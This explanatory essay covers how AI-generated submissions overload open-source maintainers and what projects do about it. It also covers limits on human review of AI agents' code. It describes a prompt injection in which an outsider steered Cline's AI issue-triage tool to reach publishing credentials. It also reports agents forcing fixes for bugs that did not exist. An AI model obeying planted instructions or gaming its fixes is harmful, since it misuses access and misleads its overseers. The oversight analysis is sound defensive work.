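Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The infected releases had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use. If Freund had ignored the delay, the infected releases might have reached those stable versions within months.

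The attacker, Jia Tan, gained control of xz by doing a maintainer's work well for long enough to build a record of good contributions, which projects usually treat as evidence of trustworthiness. Overload can come from a fall in review capacity as well as from a rise in submissions. xz received only a modest number of patches, but Collin had too little time and energy even for those, and the complaints made that shortage harder to bear.

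Soon after the discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that it had also received suspicious emails. The senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project, although they had done little work on it. The foundation refused. Others may have been trying the same kind of takeover that succeeded with xz.

### AI and the price of trust

There is no sign that Jia Tan used AI, and much of the groundwork came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The attack required technical skill and years of steady work. AI agents could considerably reduce the steady work, because they can now fix ordinary bugs, answer reviewers and write complaints under several names.

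In an early example from February 2026, the supply-chain monitoring company Socket described an AI agent that used the name Kai Gritun on GitHub. Within a couple of weeks, the agent had opened about 100 pull requests across roughly 95 projects, and some well-known projects had merged its work. Socket found nothing malicious in the code, and the agent advertised paid services in emails to maintainers, but whoever ran it had built a public record of contributions in days.

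An attacker would still have to turn such a record into rights over a project. At Python, that takes an invitation from a core team member and a vote, and a few merged fixes would not be enough. A tired maintainer working alone may ask for much less. Using AI for an attack like the one on xz is therefore plausible, but a single attacker doing so at hundreds of projects at once is still speculative. Investigators might also detect such a campaign by comparing the same agent's behaviour across projects.

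### Why maintainers leave

A project can also lose its maintainers without an attacker pushing them out. In October 2026, the Mbed TLS project announced that its maintainers would stop working on the library in April 2027. Mbed TLS encrypts network connections, especially in small devices, and checks the digital certificates that prove a server's identity. Security fixes will end unless new maintainers join in time.

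Dr Jon EA Ltd's *Mbed TLS Is Losing Its TLS Maintainers* (2026) describes the plans in detail but gives no reason for the decision, and neither does Stenberg. Mbed TLS therefore should not count as evidence that AI submissions drive maintainers away, even though the announcement came during a record wave of AI-generated vulnerability reports. The team is not giving up open-source work altogether, since it will continue to maintain TF-PSA-Crypto, a cryptography library that it separated from Mbed TLS.

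Mbed TLS shows what happens when maintainers of critical software leave. One version of the library was supposed to receive security fixes until 2029, but for the parts that lost maintainers, this now depends on finding successors. Mbed TLS comes with the standard software kit for the Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap miniature computer, and many other connected devices use it. curl also supports it, but Stenberg expects that curl might have to drop that support by the summer of 2027.

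The Mbed TLS team is asking for engineers and funding, and Linaro, an engineering organisation, is looking for ways to share the costs among companies. Giving six months' notice is much safer than quietly handing control to the first person who offers. New maintainers will still need time to learn the code, and the remaining users will have to judge whether to trust them.

The evidence that AI submissions drive people out comes mostly from testimony, such as the mentors' emails about burnout. Departures from well-known projects are hard to interpret because people also leave due to new jobs, illness or a loss of interest, and outsiders rarely learn the reason. For example, Daniel Gustafsson left curl's security team in October 2026, but Stenberg gave no reason for that in his email either.

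### Attacks on automated triage

Overloaded projects increasingly let AI tools sort issues and pull requests. An attacker can write an issue or pull request so that the tool treats its text as an instruction. The damage is small if the tool can only apply labels, but if it has access to passwords or to the system that publishes releases, the attacker may be able to misuse that access without a maintainer's approval.

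In early 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could manipulate the AI tool that sorted issues for Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and use it to reach the project's publishing credentials. The project removed the tool after Khan made the problem public, but one credential remained valid. Someone then used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent on users' computers. This version stayed available for about eight hours.

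Here the attempt to save maintainers' time created a new weakness. A human triager can also be tricked, but usually reads the message before acting and would find an instruction addressed to a machine odd. Limiting what an automated tool may do reduces the danger, but also limits how much work the tool can take over.

### Attacks through trusted accounts

Some of the worst recent attacks did not depend on getting a stranger's pull request past a reviewer. One was Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through the JavaScript registry npm in September 2025. It searched infected developers' computers and automated build systems for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and released new versions. Anyone who installed one of these versions could then spread the worm further.

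The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 packages affected by the worm, and a second wave followed in November. The worm published new versions through real maintainers' accounts, so npm had no obvious reason to refuse them. The publishing process did not include a review, so spending fewer hours on AI slop would not have stopped the attack.

Other attacks that exploit AI also bypass maintainers. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of AI's effects on open-source software, lists more than 400 malicious add-ons for AI agents that attackers uploaded to a public marketplace in January 2026. It also mentions packages with names that AI tools tend to invent. When a coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for people to install it. These attacks affect the same supply chain, but they are not evidence that overloaded review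 caused the harm.

Attacks through trusted accounts are a strong argument against shutting out strangers. Jia Tan was trusted by the time the backdoor went in, and Shai-Hulud used accounts that were trusted from the start. A filter for poor work would have let Jia Tan's early patches through, because they were good. Refusing all outside patches would have kept Jia Tan out, but it would also have left Collin without help from honest contributors. Screening would have had a better chance at ETHcode, where the attacker used a new account with no history.

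Having a second person check trusted maintainers' work would address the xz attack more directly. That person would have had to compare the published release with the code in the repository, because part of the attack was only in the release. Projects with a single maintainer could not easily arrange this, and an exhausted maintainer would struggle to train a colleague.

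## Trials of remedies: how projects limit and sort submissions

Most overloaded projects have changed how they handle submissions before review, and few have found more reviewers. Projects often make several changes within a few months, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

### Who may submit

For 18 years, anyone with a GitHub account could by default send a pull request to a public project. In February 2026, GitHub introduced two settings that let maintainers restrict this. One lets only collaborators (people with write access to the repository) open pull requests, and the other turns pull requests off and hides the existing ones (Shigeoka, 2026, *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*). A user who replied to GitHub's *New release* announcement called the feature "anti-OSS" because it keeps new people out, and asked for a way to detect AI agents instead. GitHub has acknowledged that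 restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors most, and made the settings optional for that reason.

tldraw, a toolkit for adding a drawing canvas to websites, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close all outside pull requests. (Anyone can read tldraw's code, but using it in a product requires a licence key, so it is not open source in the strict sense.) Its founder, Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, describes a loop between two AI tools. Ruiz used one to turn hasty notes into detailed issues. When a note was too vague, the tool sometimes described a bug that did not exist. Outsiders gave these issues to their own AI agents, which wrote fixes for the imaginary bugs. Someone needed to read each issue first and decide whether it made sense, and outsiders did not know the project well enough to do that.

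Ruiz called the policy temporary until GitHub offered better tools. GitHub released its new settings a month later, but tldraw reaffirmed the policy in the summer, according to Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering. tldraw refuses outside code but invites bug reports and suggestions, according to its *Contributing* page. Ruiz also had a more basic reason that no GitHub setting could remove. If maintainers can easily produce the code with their own AI tools, a correct patch from a stranger saves them only a few minutes. In the review threshold, V becomes so small that reviewing is not worthwhile even when q is high.

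Other projects have restricted outside contributions to different degrees. OpenAI has accepted only invited pull requests to Codex, its open-source coding agent, since January and closes the rest without review. Shigeoka reports that some outsiders responded by filing feature requests with links to code they had already written, so part of the load moved from pull requests to issues. Joplin, a note-taking program, still accepts pull requests from long-term contributors. It closes those from newcomers unread because it lacks review capacity, according to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*.

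The web browser Ladybird set the strictest limits. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) announced in June that only maintainers would introduce code from then on. More than 1,200 people had contributed to the project. The project closed all open pull requests and barred people from sending code by email or through issues instead. Kling gave security as a main reason, since a browser handles untrusted data from the whole internet and attackers have patiently earned maintainers' trust before. Critics replied that concentrating control in a few maintainers creates its own weak point.

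Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring disclosure of AI use in August 2025. In January 2026 it restricted AI-generated contributions to maintainers and to issues the project had already accepted. It also bans anyone who sends bad AI-generated work, but offers to help junior developers who put the AI aside and make an effort.

Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, then built Vouch, a tool that keeps a list of trusted people in a text file in the repository. Outsiders cannot submit a pull request until someone already trusted vouches for them. Opening a new account does not put anyone back on the list, which solves a problem curl had with bans. But a newcomer first has to get a trusted member's attention, and people would probably have vouched for Jia Tan, the attacker who spent years helping xz. Shigeoka reports that a growing number of projects use Vouch, which shows only that maintainers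 expect it to help.

### Bans on AI-generated work

Members of Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts code as an alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to ban "vibe-coded" projects from the site. Codeberg did not ban AI-generated contributions. Its *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* explains that projects with an active community or a long history before AI are unlikely to be affected, even if they have accepted such contributions.

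The decision protects Codeberg's servers more than its users' review time. Some AI-written projects with one developer and almost no users were using as much storage and computing as Codeberg's largest community projects, while the price of one type of drive had risen from €700 to €3,700. The informal guidelines do help reviewers in one way, by warning that people who send AI-generated work to projects that prohibit it may no longer be welcome. Software developer Ronacher objects that authorship is hard to measure and that a host should be predictable and reasonably neutral.

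Some projects ban AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a Linux system, has done so since April 2024, and NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval from its core team. RedMonk considers enforcement largely symbolic, because AI-written code is becoming impossible to recognise. One option in Debian's *General Resolution* on AI would have banned such work from direct contributions to Debian, though its text acknowledged that enforcement could be difficult. Debian seems to have chosen a milder option, since F-Droid's *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* proposes copying a text called "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which it describes as the new Debian policy.

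### How many submissions one person may send

Since June 2026, maintainers on GitHub have been able to cap how many pull requests each person without write access may have open at once. Someone at the limit has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub announced that organisations can apply a cap to all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

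The effect of a cap depends on how quickly maintainers deal with submissions. A person who always has the maximum number open can send new ones at a rate of

cap / average time each one stays open.

A cap on each person's open pull requests slows submissions when reviewers fall behind, but gives little protection to a project that rejects quickly. With a cap of three, someone whose pull requests stay open for two weeks can send an average of 1.5 a week. If maintainers close each one after six hours, the same person can send twelve a day. The cap also doesn't limit the number of contributors, so 100 new accounts could still open 300 pull requests.

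GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* relies on praise from maintainers of three projects, AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw, and gives no figures from before and after a cap. The AutoGPT maintainer said the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. But GitHub chose the quotations to promote its own feature, and projects that saw no benefit had no reason to appear. GitHub is also working on caps for issues and looking for ways to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects, since a limit in each repository does not stop them.

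### What must come with a submission

Many popular projects have no written AI policy. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study that found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects with explicit policies. The policies may not have caused this, since projects that write policies may already be better organised.

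Within weeks of Ghostty's disclosure rule, about half of its pull requests disclosed AI use, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Among pull requests that maintainers elsewhere had labelled as slop, only about 14% of authors disclosed AI use up front. Although the figures come from different projects, they suggest that disclosure rules work mainly on people who already cooperate. The rules still save time if reviewers adjust their effort, as Hashimoto does by putting less work into feedback when only an AI is on the other side.

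Reviewers cannot easily check a disclosure of AI use, but they can question the contributor who made it. FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program, has *Rules regarding AI generated patches* that require contributors to review AI output themselves and be able to explain their design decisions. Contributors can also get those explanations from an AI tool, so the rule works best when reviewers ask about something specific to the project.

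Projects also ask for evidence that a change works. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with code-review experience how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automatic tests:

| Type of change | Willing if written by a person | Willing if written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
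| Faster code | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The question about AI-written changes always came second and emphasized human explanation more, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits. Even so, most reviewers wanted more than passing tests for riskier changes, whoever had written the code. When the researchers asked for new team rules, a third of usable answers proposed evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a plan for undoing a failed database change.

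When a project requires an approved issue, contributors and maintainers discuss a change before anyone writes code. Ruiz once sent Excalidraw, another drawing tool, a pull request with new arrowheads, and the maintainers closed it and pointed to their rule that issues come first. The later discussion showed that the difficult part was designing how users would choose an arrowhead, and the maintainers accepted Ruiz's second pull request. The rule also means that maintainers have to assess the issues. At tldraw, a link to an issue proved nothing because no one had checked the issue. Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that marking an issue as suitable for beginners now brings a flood of poor AI-generated work within 24 hours.

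### What machines check first

Simple bots can enforce rules that need no judgement. Django, a Python framework for building websites, uses a bot to close pull requests that do not follow its guidelines and tell the sender what to fix. Wiles, a member of Django's steering council, says in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026) that this is "working surprisingly well", but gives no figures. Wiles stresses that the message must be detailed and kind, so that it teaches newcomers instead of driving them away.

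A simple rule does more harm when it replaces judgement. In January 2025, Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, began closing issues that had been inactive for two years, and it later shortened the limit to 18 months. The backlog shrank, but the project also closed reports of real bugs that nobody had dealt with.

In August 2026 the Next.js team had an AI agent research the issues instead. According to Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, the agent read each discussion, searched for related fixes and, where necessary, tried to reproduce the bug in current versions. It then looked for evidence against its own conclusion. Maintainers read the results and decided what to close. Two other projects have published similar figures:

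| Project and method | Open issues before | Open issues after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next.js: closing inactive issues | 3,109 | 2,244 | 19 months |
| Next.js: AI research, maintainers decide | 2,244 | 995 | Under 4 weeks |
| AI SDK: team of agents | 1,022 | 844 | About 6 weeks |
| Astro: team of agents | More than 200 | About 30 | Several months |

Users asked Next.js to reopen only three of the 1,462 issues closed in that period. This is a good sign, but the count probably understates the mistakes, because the 14-day window for automatic reopening had not run out for the most recent closures, and people who reported a bug years ago may no longer follow it. At an average of 30 minutes per issue, researching the whole backlog would have taken about 1,100 hours of agent time. Next.js has since started letting agents close up to 25 clear cases a week without a maintainer, if two agents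 agree.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI features into applications, had 1,000 issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a team of agents that each do one job. In July, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent classified this as a feature request. Another wrote a small test confirming that the feature was missing and drew up a specification. A third built the feature, ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked and opened a pull request. A fourth assessed the pull request for risks. Grammel then read the evidence and the code and merged the change, and agents prepared versions for two older releases.

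After four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests merged each week, and they closed more than three quarters of the issues closed in July. A person still merges every change, so the agents have given reviewers new work, including updates to older versions that the team used to skip. That work should be easier to review because each change comes with evidence from a process the team designed. The output is useful, but it does not show that the team has cleared its review queue, and Grammel and Dodds do not report what happened to the 800 pull requests.

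Astro, a web framework, has anyone who reports a bug do part of the checking. Phillips explains in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count* that separate agents reproduce the bug, find its cause, check whether the behaviour was intended and write a fix. The team split the work because a single agent tended to force a fix even when there was no bug. The reporter then tries the fix, and the system opens a pull request only if they confirm that it works.

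The agents still made mistakes that a reporter would not have noticed. In one part of Astro, they kept changing the same condition, which fixed the reported bug but broke something else. They stopped after the maintainers added a comment explaining what the condition was for.

All of these figures come from companies that sell related services. Vercel's agents run on its own cloud platform, and Phillips's article appeared on the blog of Cloudflare, whose AI service runs Astro's agents. The counts of open issues are public, but they don't show how many hours maintainers saved. Automated triage also exposes projects to hidden instructions in issues, as the attack on Cline showed. Next.js therefore prevented its research agent from changing anything outside an isolated environment, and the AI SDK team gives each agent only the passwords its task needs.

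Agents may be better suited to clearing issues than pull requests. Of the issues Next.js closed, 72% were already fixed, duplicates, or complaints about intended behaviour, all of which an agent can look up. Whether to accept new code depends more on the project's plans. Lamb says that maintainers at Apache DataFusion increasingly approve pull requests seemingly only because an AI agent has approved them, and that the code has suffered.

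### What people read first at DataFusion

DataFusion, the query engine that Lamb helps maintain, tried several of these measures in the autumn, when its backlog of open pull requests reached 500. From June to October, the number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled, and some accounts had opened more than 500 across GitHub. The project made these changes:

| Change | How it works |
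|---|---|
| Cap | Contributors without write access may have three pull requests open, not counting drafts. |
| Rule against unsupervised agents | Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close others sooner. |
| Label for prolific authors | A script finds people who probably put little effort into each pull request. Maintainers close their work if they do not answer comments or paste in AI replies. |
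| Tests in contributors' copies | Automatic tests run on the contributor's GitHub allowance instead of the project's. |
| More requests for changes | Lamb also checks pull requests that others have approved, and asks for clearer or smaller versions. |

Moving the tests had the clearest effect. On the worst days, tests had taken more than seven hours to start, and afterwards the wait fell to minutes. There is little doubt that the move worked, because it removed the jobs causing the delay.

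Asking for changes also improved individual pull requests. One shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and another from 1,526 to 1,164 after Lamb told the author to read the AI-written comments and rephrase them. In another case, people had sent patches for particular kinds of queries, and each patch introduced new errors. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

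The cap was in place by 19 October, but on 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the changes, but the cap could do little about the growing number of new accounts.

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) changes the order of review, giving priority to pull requests from people who use the software, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep working on them. Next come pull requests from people who have contributed before, those that other contributors have approved, and those from GitHub accounts that are more than a year old with a reasonable history. The principle is to match the reviewer's effort to the author's. For a newcomer, approval from another contributor may be the easiest of these to get quickly, but that contributor also has to find time to review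 the pull request.

### Whether filters are fair to newcomers

The main objection to these measures is that many of them filter submissions by who sent them instead of by the quality of the work. A beginner with a good fix has no merged pull requests and no one to vouch for them, and often has a new account. Lamb concedes that newcomers need a record to get the reviews that would build one, but trusts that motivated people will find a way.

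In defence, Lamb argues that the open queue was not fair either. DataFusion used to give newcomers priority, and as their numbers grew, long-standing contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review. In projects that do not give newcomers priority, newcomers may wait instead. Research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that people abandon pull requests when maintainers don't respond. In another study they cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience had discouraged them. A newcomer who is refused quickly at least knows to spend their time elsewhere.

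This is a good argument against leaving the queue as it is, but a weaker one for shutting strangers out, because projects have options in between. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how they handle newcomers whose pull requests look like careless AI output. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Ask the contributor to show that they understand the change | 55.6% |
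| Ask them to discuss the issue before sending code | 38.1% |
| Apply a stricter standard than for established contributors | 33.1% |
| Run automated screening before human review | 29.7% |
| Move the pull request down the queue | 23.8% |
| No special handling | 16.7% |
| Close it if it looks like unedited AI output | 12.6% |

Most of these reviewers would leave newcomers a way to contribute. In written answers, they generally considered stricter treatment fair when a contributor had left the explaining and testing to them, but not for AI use alone. The researchers conclude that projects can fairly treat contributors differently, but must tell them what is missing and let them come back with it. Django's bot meets this standard, while Joplin's pause does not, because newcomers can do nothing to qualify.

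The reviewers may have described themselves as more patient than they are. Another study cited by Rahman and colleagues found that aggressive closing was the most common countermeasure in projects' written policies. The researchers suggest that projects receiving many submissions may adopt rules that individual reviewers would not choose. Lamb's use of account age also conflicts with the low value most respondents placed on GitHub profiles.

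A project that shuts out newcomers loses little code at first. In earlier research on popular GitHub projects, casual contributors made up almost half of contributors but wrote less than 2% of the changes. The larger loss is future maintainers. Fred Schott, the creator of Astro, also runs Flue, an agent framework project that converts every outside pull request into an issue or a discussion. He told Latent Space that if a project keeps narrowing, nobody will be there when its few maintainers go on holiday. Latent Space suggests that newcomers could still earn trust through discussions, but AI tools can write discussion posts as easily as code.

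A project that no longer reads most strangers' work could still review a small random sample of it. This would give every newcomer some chance of being reviewed and show the maintainers how much good work they are missing.

### Measures with figures and measures with supporters

No project described here has shown that a cap, a disclosure rule or a vouching system shrank its queue of pull requests. The published figures that improved after a change were for issues and waiting times for tests. Of these projects, only DataFusion has published counts of open pull requests from around the time of its changes, and its queue kept growing. The support for the other measures comes from maintainers who like them. Their opinions matter because they do the work, but most of them spoke soon after adopting a measure they had chosen.

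Unlike other remedies, closing a project to outsiders is certain to reduce the number of outside pull requests under review, so the important question is whether the project later lacks ideas, fixes or maintainers. Closures that began in 2026 are too recent to show this.

GitHub could run a better test than any single project. It could recruit several hundred projects that want a cap, switch it on for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' waiting times and numbers of returning newcomers after six months. Because every project would have wanted the cap and chance would decide which ones got it, the two groups should be similar in how overloaded or organised they were.

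### Paying for more reviewers

A filter can shorten a queue as much as an extra paid reviewer can, but the project then reviews fewer submissions. Suppose 12 pull requests arrive each week and the project's one reviewer can check 10, so the backlog keeps growing. A filter that removes four a week brings the average delay down to half a week. So does a paid part-time reviewer who can check another four, if the two reviewers work like one faster reviewer. The project reviews eight pull requests a week with the filter and all 12 with the extra reviewer. If the four that the filter removes are worthless, the filter is the better choice because it costs less. If they are good, the project loses four useful contributions every week.

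Funding is therefore most valuable to projects that receive more good work than they can handle. None of the projects described here has published figures on how adding a paid reviewer changed its queue. Shigeoka recommends that companies sponsor projects they depend on, and Koren and colleagues have proposed that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers. Mbed TLS has asked for money and engineers. Whether such funding reduces a backlog depends on how much of it pays for review, since developers can also spend it on new features.

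Even well-funded projects may restrict outside contributions. Ladybird received $1 million from a founder of GitHub and has support from Shopify and Cloudflare, but it stopped accepting outside code. OpenAI can afford to hire reviewers for Codex, but it accepts outside contributions only by invitation. Both projects concluded that outside code was not worth the cost or the risk, and a larger budget would not change that conclusion.

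A new reviewer also has to learn the project, which takes up existing reviewers' time at first. Lamb says the scarce resource at DataFusion is review time from people who understand the system, and he plans to spend most of it on users who want to understand the system better and help develop it.

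## Projection: what this implies for human oversight of AI agents

Companies now give AI agents much of their own software work and rely on people to check it. If the agents' output grows but the time people have for checking does not, people must either check a smaller share of the work or check each piece less carefully.

Suppose a company has 100 hours a week to review its agents' changes, and reviewing each change properly takes one hour. If the agents make 1,000 changes a week, reviewers can cover 10% of them. If the agents make 2,000, that share falls to 5% unless the company adds review hours or makes reviews faster.

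The share of agents' work that humans review does not have to fall immediately. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, human review of agents' work became more common between mid-2025 and early 2026. Teams that review very little at first can choose to review more. But GitHub's count of agents' pull requests then grew sixfold in six months, and no team can keep up with such growth for long just by trying harder.

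### The chance of finding a harmful change

Suppose that five of the 1,000 changes are harmful and reviewers examine a random 10%. Each harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping examination, so the chance that reviewers examine at least one of the five is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If output doubles and reviewers still examine 100 changes, they cover 5%, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

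This assumes that the extra 1,000 changes are all harmless. If the number of harmful changes also doubles, from five to ten, the chance of examining at least one of them stays at about 40%, but the average number that nobody examines rises from 4.5 to 9.5.

Examining at least one of the harmful changes is most useful when they have a common cause. If one faulty agent made all five, a company that finds one can stop the agent and review the rest of its work, whereas finding one of five unrelated mistakes leaves the other four in place.

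Reviewers also have to recognise the harm when they see it. Reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues found about half of the planted bugs, and the last column of the table assumes the same success rate.

| How reviewers choose changes | Chance of examining any given harmful change | Chance of examining at least one of five | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 10% of all changes | 10% | 41% | 23% |
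| At random, 5% of all changes | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| By risk, with a good ranking | 50% | 97% | 76% |
| By risk, when harmful changes look routine | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The last two rows use invented numbers to show what targeted sampling can do. If a company can tell which changes are risky, for example because they affect passwords or payments, its reviewers can examine few changes and still see most of the harmful ones. If it ranks the changes wrongly, they catch fewer harmful ones than they would by choosing at random. The attacker at ETHcode hid two malicious lines in what looked like a routine modernisation, and a ranking based on the change's description could have put it near the bottom.

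Reviewers can protect themselves by choosing some changes at random. They lose some of the benefit of targeting, but they can find out whether the ranking is missing things.

### How AI developers review their agents' code

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described running out of review time. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, published in February 2026, describes an internal product that a small team built without typing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote more than a million lines in five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which is about 25 a day for seven engineers (Lopopolo, 2026).

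Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the code until all the reviewing agents approve. People may review a pull request but do not have to. As output grew, human capacity for quality assurance became the bottleneck, so the team gave the agents more ways to check the application themselves.

According to Tessl, a company that sells tools for working with coding agents, Lopopolo said the team came to trust the code by necessity, when another engineer joined and pull requests increased faster than the team could review them. So the team cut back on human review because it had run out of time, not because it had measured the code's quality and found it good enough. The working product is evidence that the method can succeed, at least for an internal test version, but it doesn't show how many flaws a human reviewer would have caught.

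At Anthropic, a person still has to approve each change, although a group of AI reviewers now checks nearly every pull request. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Only 16% of pull requests got substantive comments before Anthropic introduced the AI reviewers, and 54% do now.

If the total time for human review stayed the same while output tripled, each approval would get a third as much time. Approval could then become a formality even though the rule has not changed. At the company that told its developers to double their output, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Anthropic's figures don't show whether this also happened at Anthropic. Both AI companies sell the tools they describe, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious but solvable.

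### Limiting output

A company could let its agents produce less. Something similar is under way at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

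arXiv had already tried several restrictions that resemble those in open-source projects. Gault (2026) lists them. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, in January it began to require that an established author endorse each new one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. It called this a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

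Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The total shows no sign that the cap slowed submissions, although one month is too short to judge.

The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, not to all of its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the physics blog telescoper (2026) pointed out. Like GitHub's cap on open pull requests, it also doesn't stop the total from growing as more people contribute.

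Still, total submissions may be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. If the cap stops those authors while many others submit one decent paper each, moderators would be better off even if the total rose. Waiting times would show whether this has happened.

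Avasthi (2026) objects to such limits altogether, because the amount of science that enters the record each month now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. The objection has merit, since some of the delayed papers will be good and readers could have judged them for themselves. It is weaker for AI agents that can change a company's live systems, because a mistake there may do harm before anyone can judge it. A limit on these agents is meant to tie their pace to human attention.

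A company could also enforce a limit much better than arXiv can. It decides how many agents run, so it can cap their combined output and pause them whenever, say, 50 changes are waiting for review. An agent can't get around the cap by opening a second account. But the company would give up work its agents could have done, perhaps while its competitors do not.

### Adding reviewers

More reviewers would let people check more without slowing the agents. Anthropic brought in reviewers on a large scale when it searched open-source software for flaws. By May 2026, its model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these, or 28%.

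The checking was clearly worth doing. The firms found that 90.6% of the flaws were real but confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62.4%, so more than a third were either wrong or less serious than the model had estimated. But the model kept producing findings. By November the firms had been paid for thousands of careful assessments, yet they had reviewed only about 17% of the model's findings across all severity levels.

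Hiring reviewers raises capacity once, while agents' output may keep multiplying. If that output doubled every year, a company with ten reviewers would need 320 after five years to review the same share of it.

Hiring more reviewers would still help, especially with the riskiest changes. Missing a problem in those changes does more harm, and their number may grow more slowly than the total.

### Letting AI review AI

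Automated review can grow along with output, and most of its published results are good. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ByteDance, where 75% of an AI reviewer's comments were correct, and from Ericsson, where developers rated 96% of 206 AI findings as correct and 69% of those as important enough to fix. In *Introducing Code Review, a new feature for Claude Code*, Anthropic's Reddit account, u/ClaudeOfficial, said that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from the company's own system as incorrect.

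These figures measure how often the reviewer is right when it reports a problem, not how many problems it misses. A reviewer that finds one real bug and misses nine has a perfect score on this measure. Engineers may also ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect.

AI review also costs money, and it costs more when the code is poor. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran the same review and repair agents on 465 agent-authored pull requests, using three different models in turn, and scored code quality from 1 to 10. Each additional point was associated with a 3.5% to 6.1% lower cost, so typical good code (9.7) would cost about 22% to 35% less than typical poor code (2.8). On poor code the agents took more steps without writing more comments. Much of this seems to come from file size, since poor code tends to be in larger files. The extra expense is modest compared with the cost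 of human labour, so cost alone is unlikely to stop companies from relying on AI reviewers.

A more serious problem is that author and reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the reviews were independent, three together would miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose 15% of flaws come from a misunderstanding that the author and all the reviewers share, such as a false belief about what a function does with an empty file. Then no number of reviews can bring the share of missed flaws below 15%.

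Such shared mistakes are plausible because the reviewer is often the same system as the author. In nearly all the conversations Zhong and colleagues found where an AI tool reviewed AI-written code, the same system had written the code. OpenAI's method of revising until every reviewing agent is satisfied has a related weakness, because it removes only the flaws that the reviewers can recognise.

There is little direct evidence about how common shared mistakes are. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites the nearest research, in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of what programs should do. Some of these descriptions accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. The judges may have shared a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the description, but they may also have missed the failures for other reasons.

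A company can reduce the risk by using a different developer's model as the reviewer, or by having the reviewer run the code without first reading the author's explanation. It can also plant known flaws and count how many the AI reviewers find. This count would provide the number missing from the published figures, but only for the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

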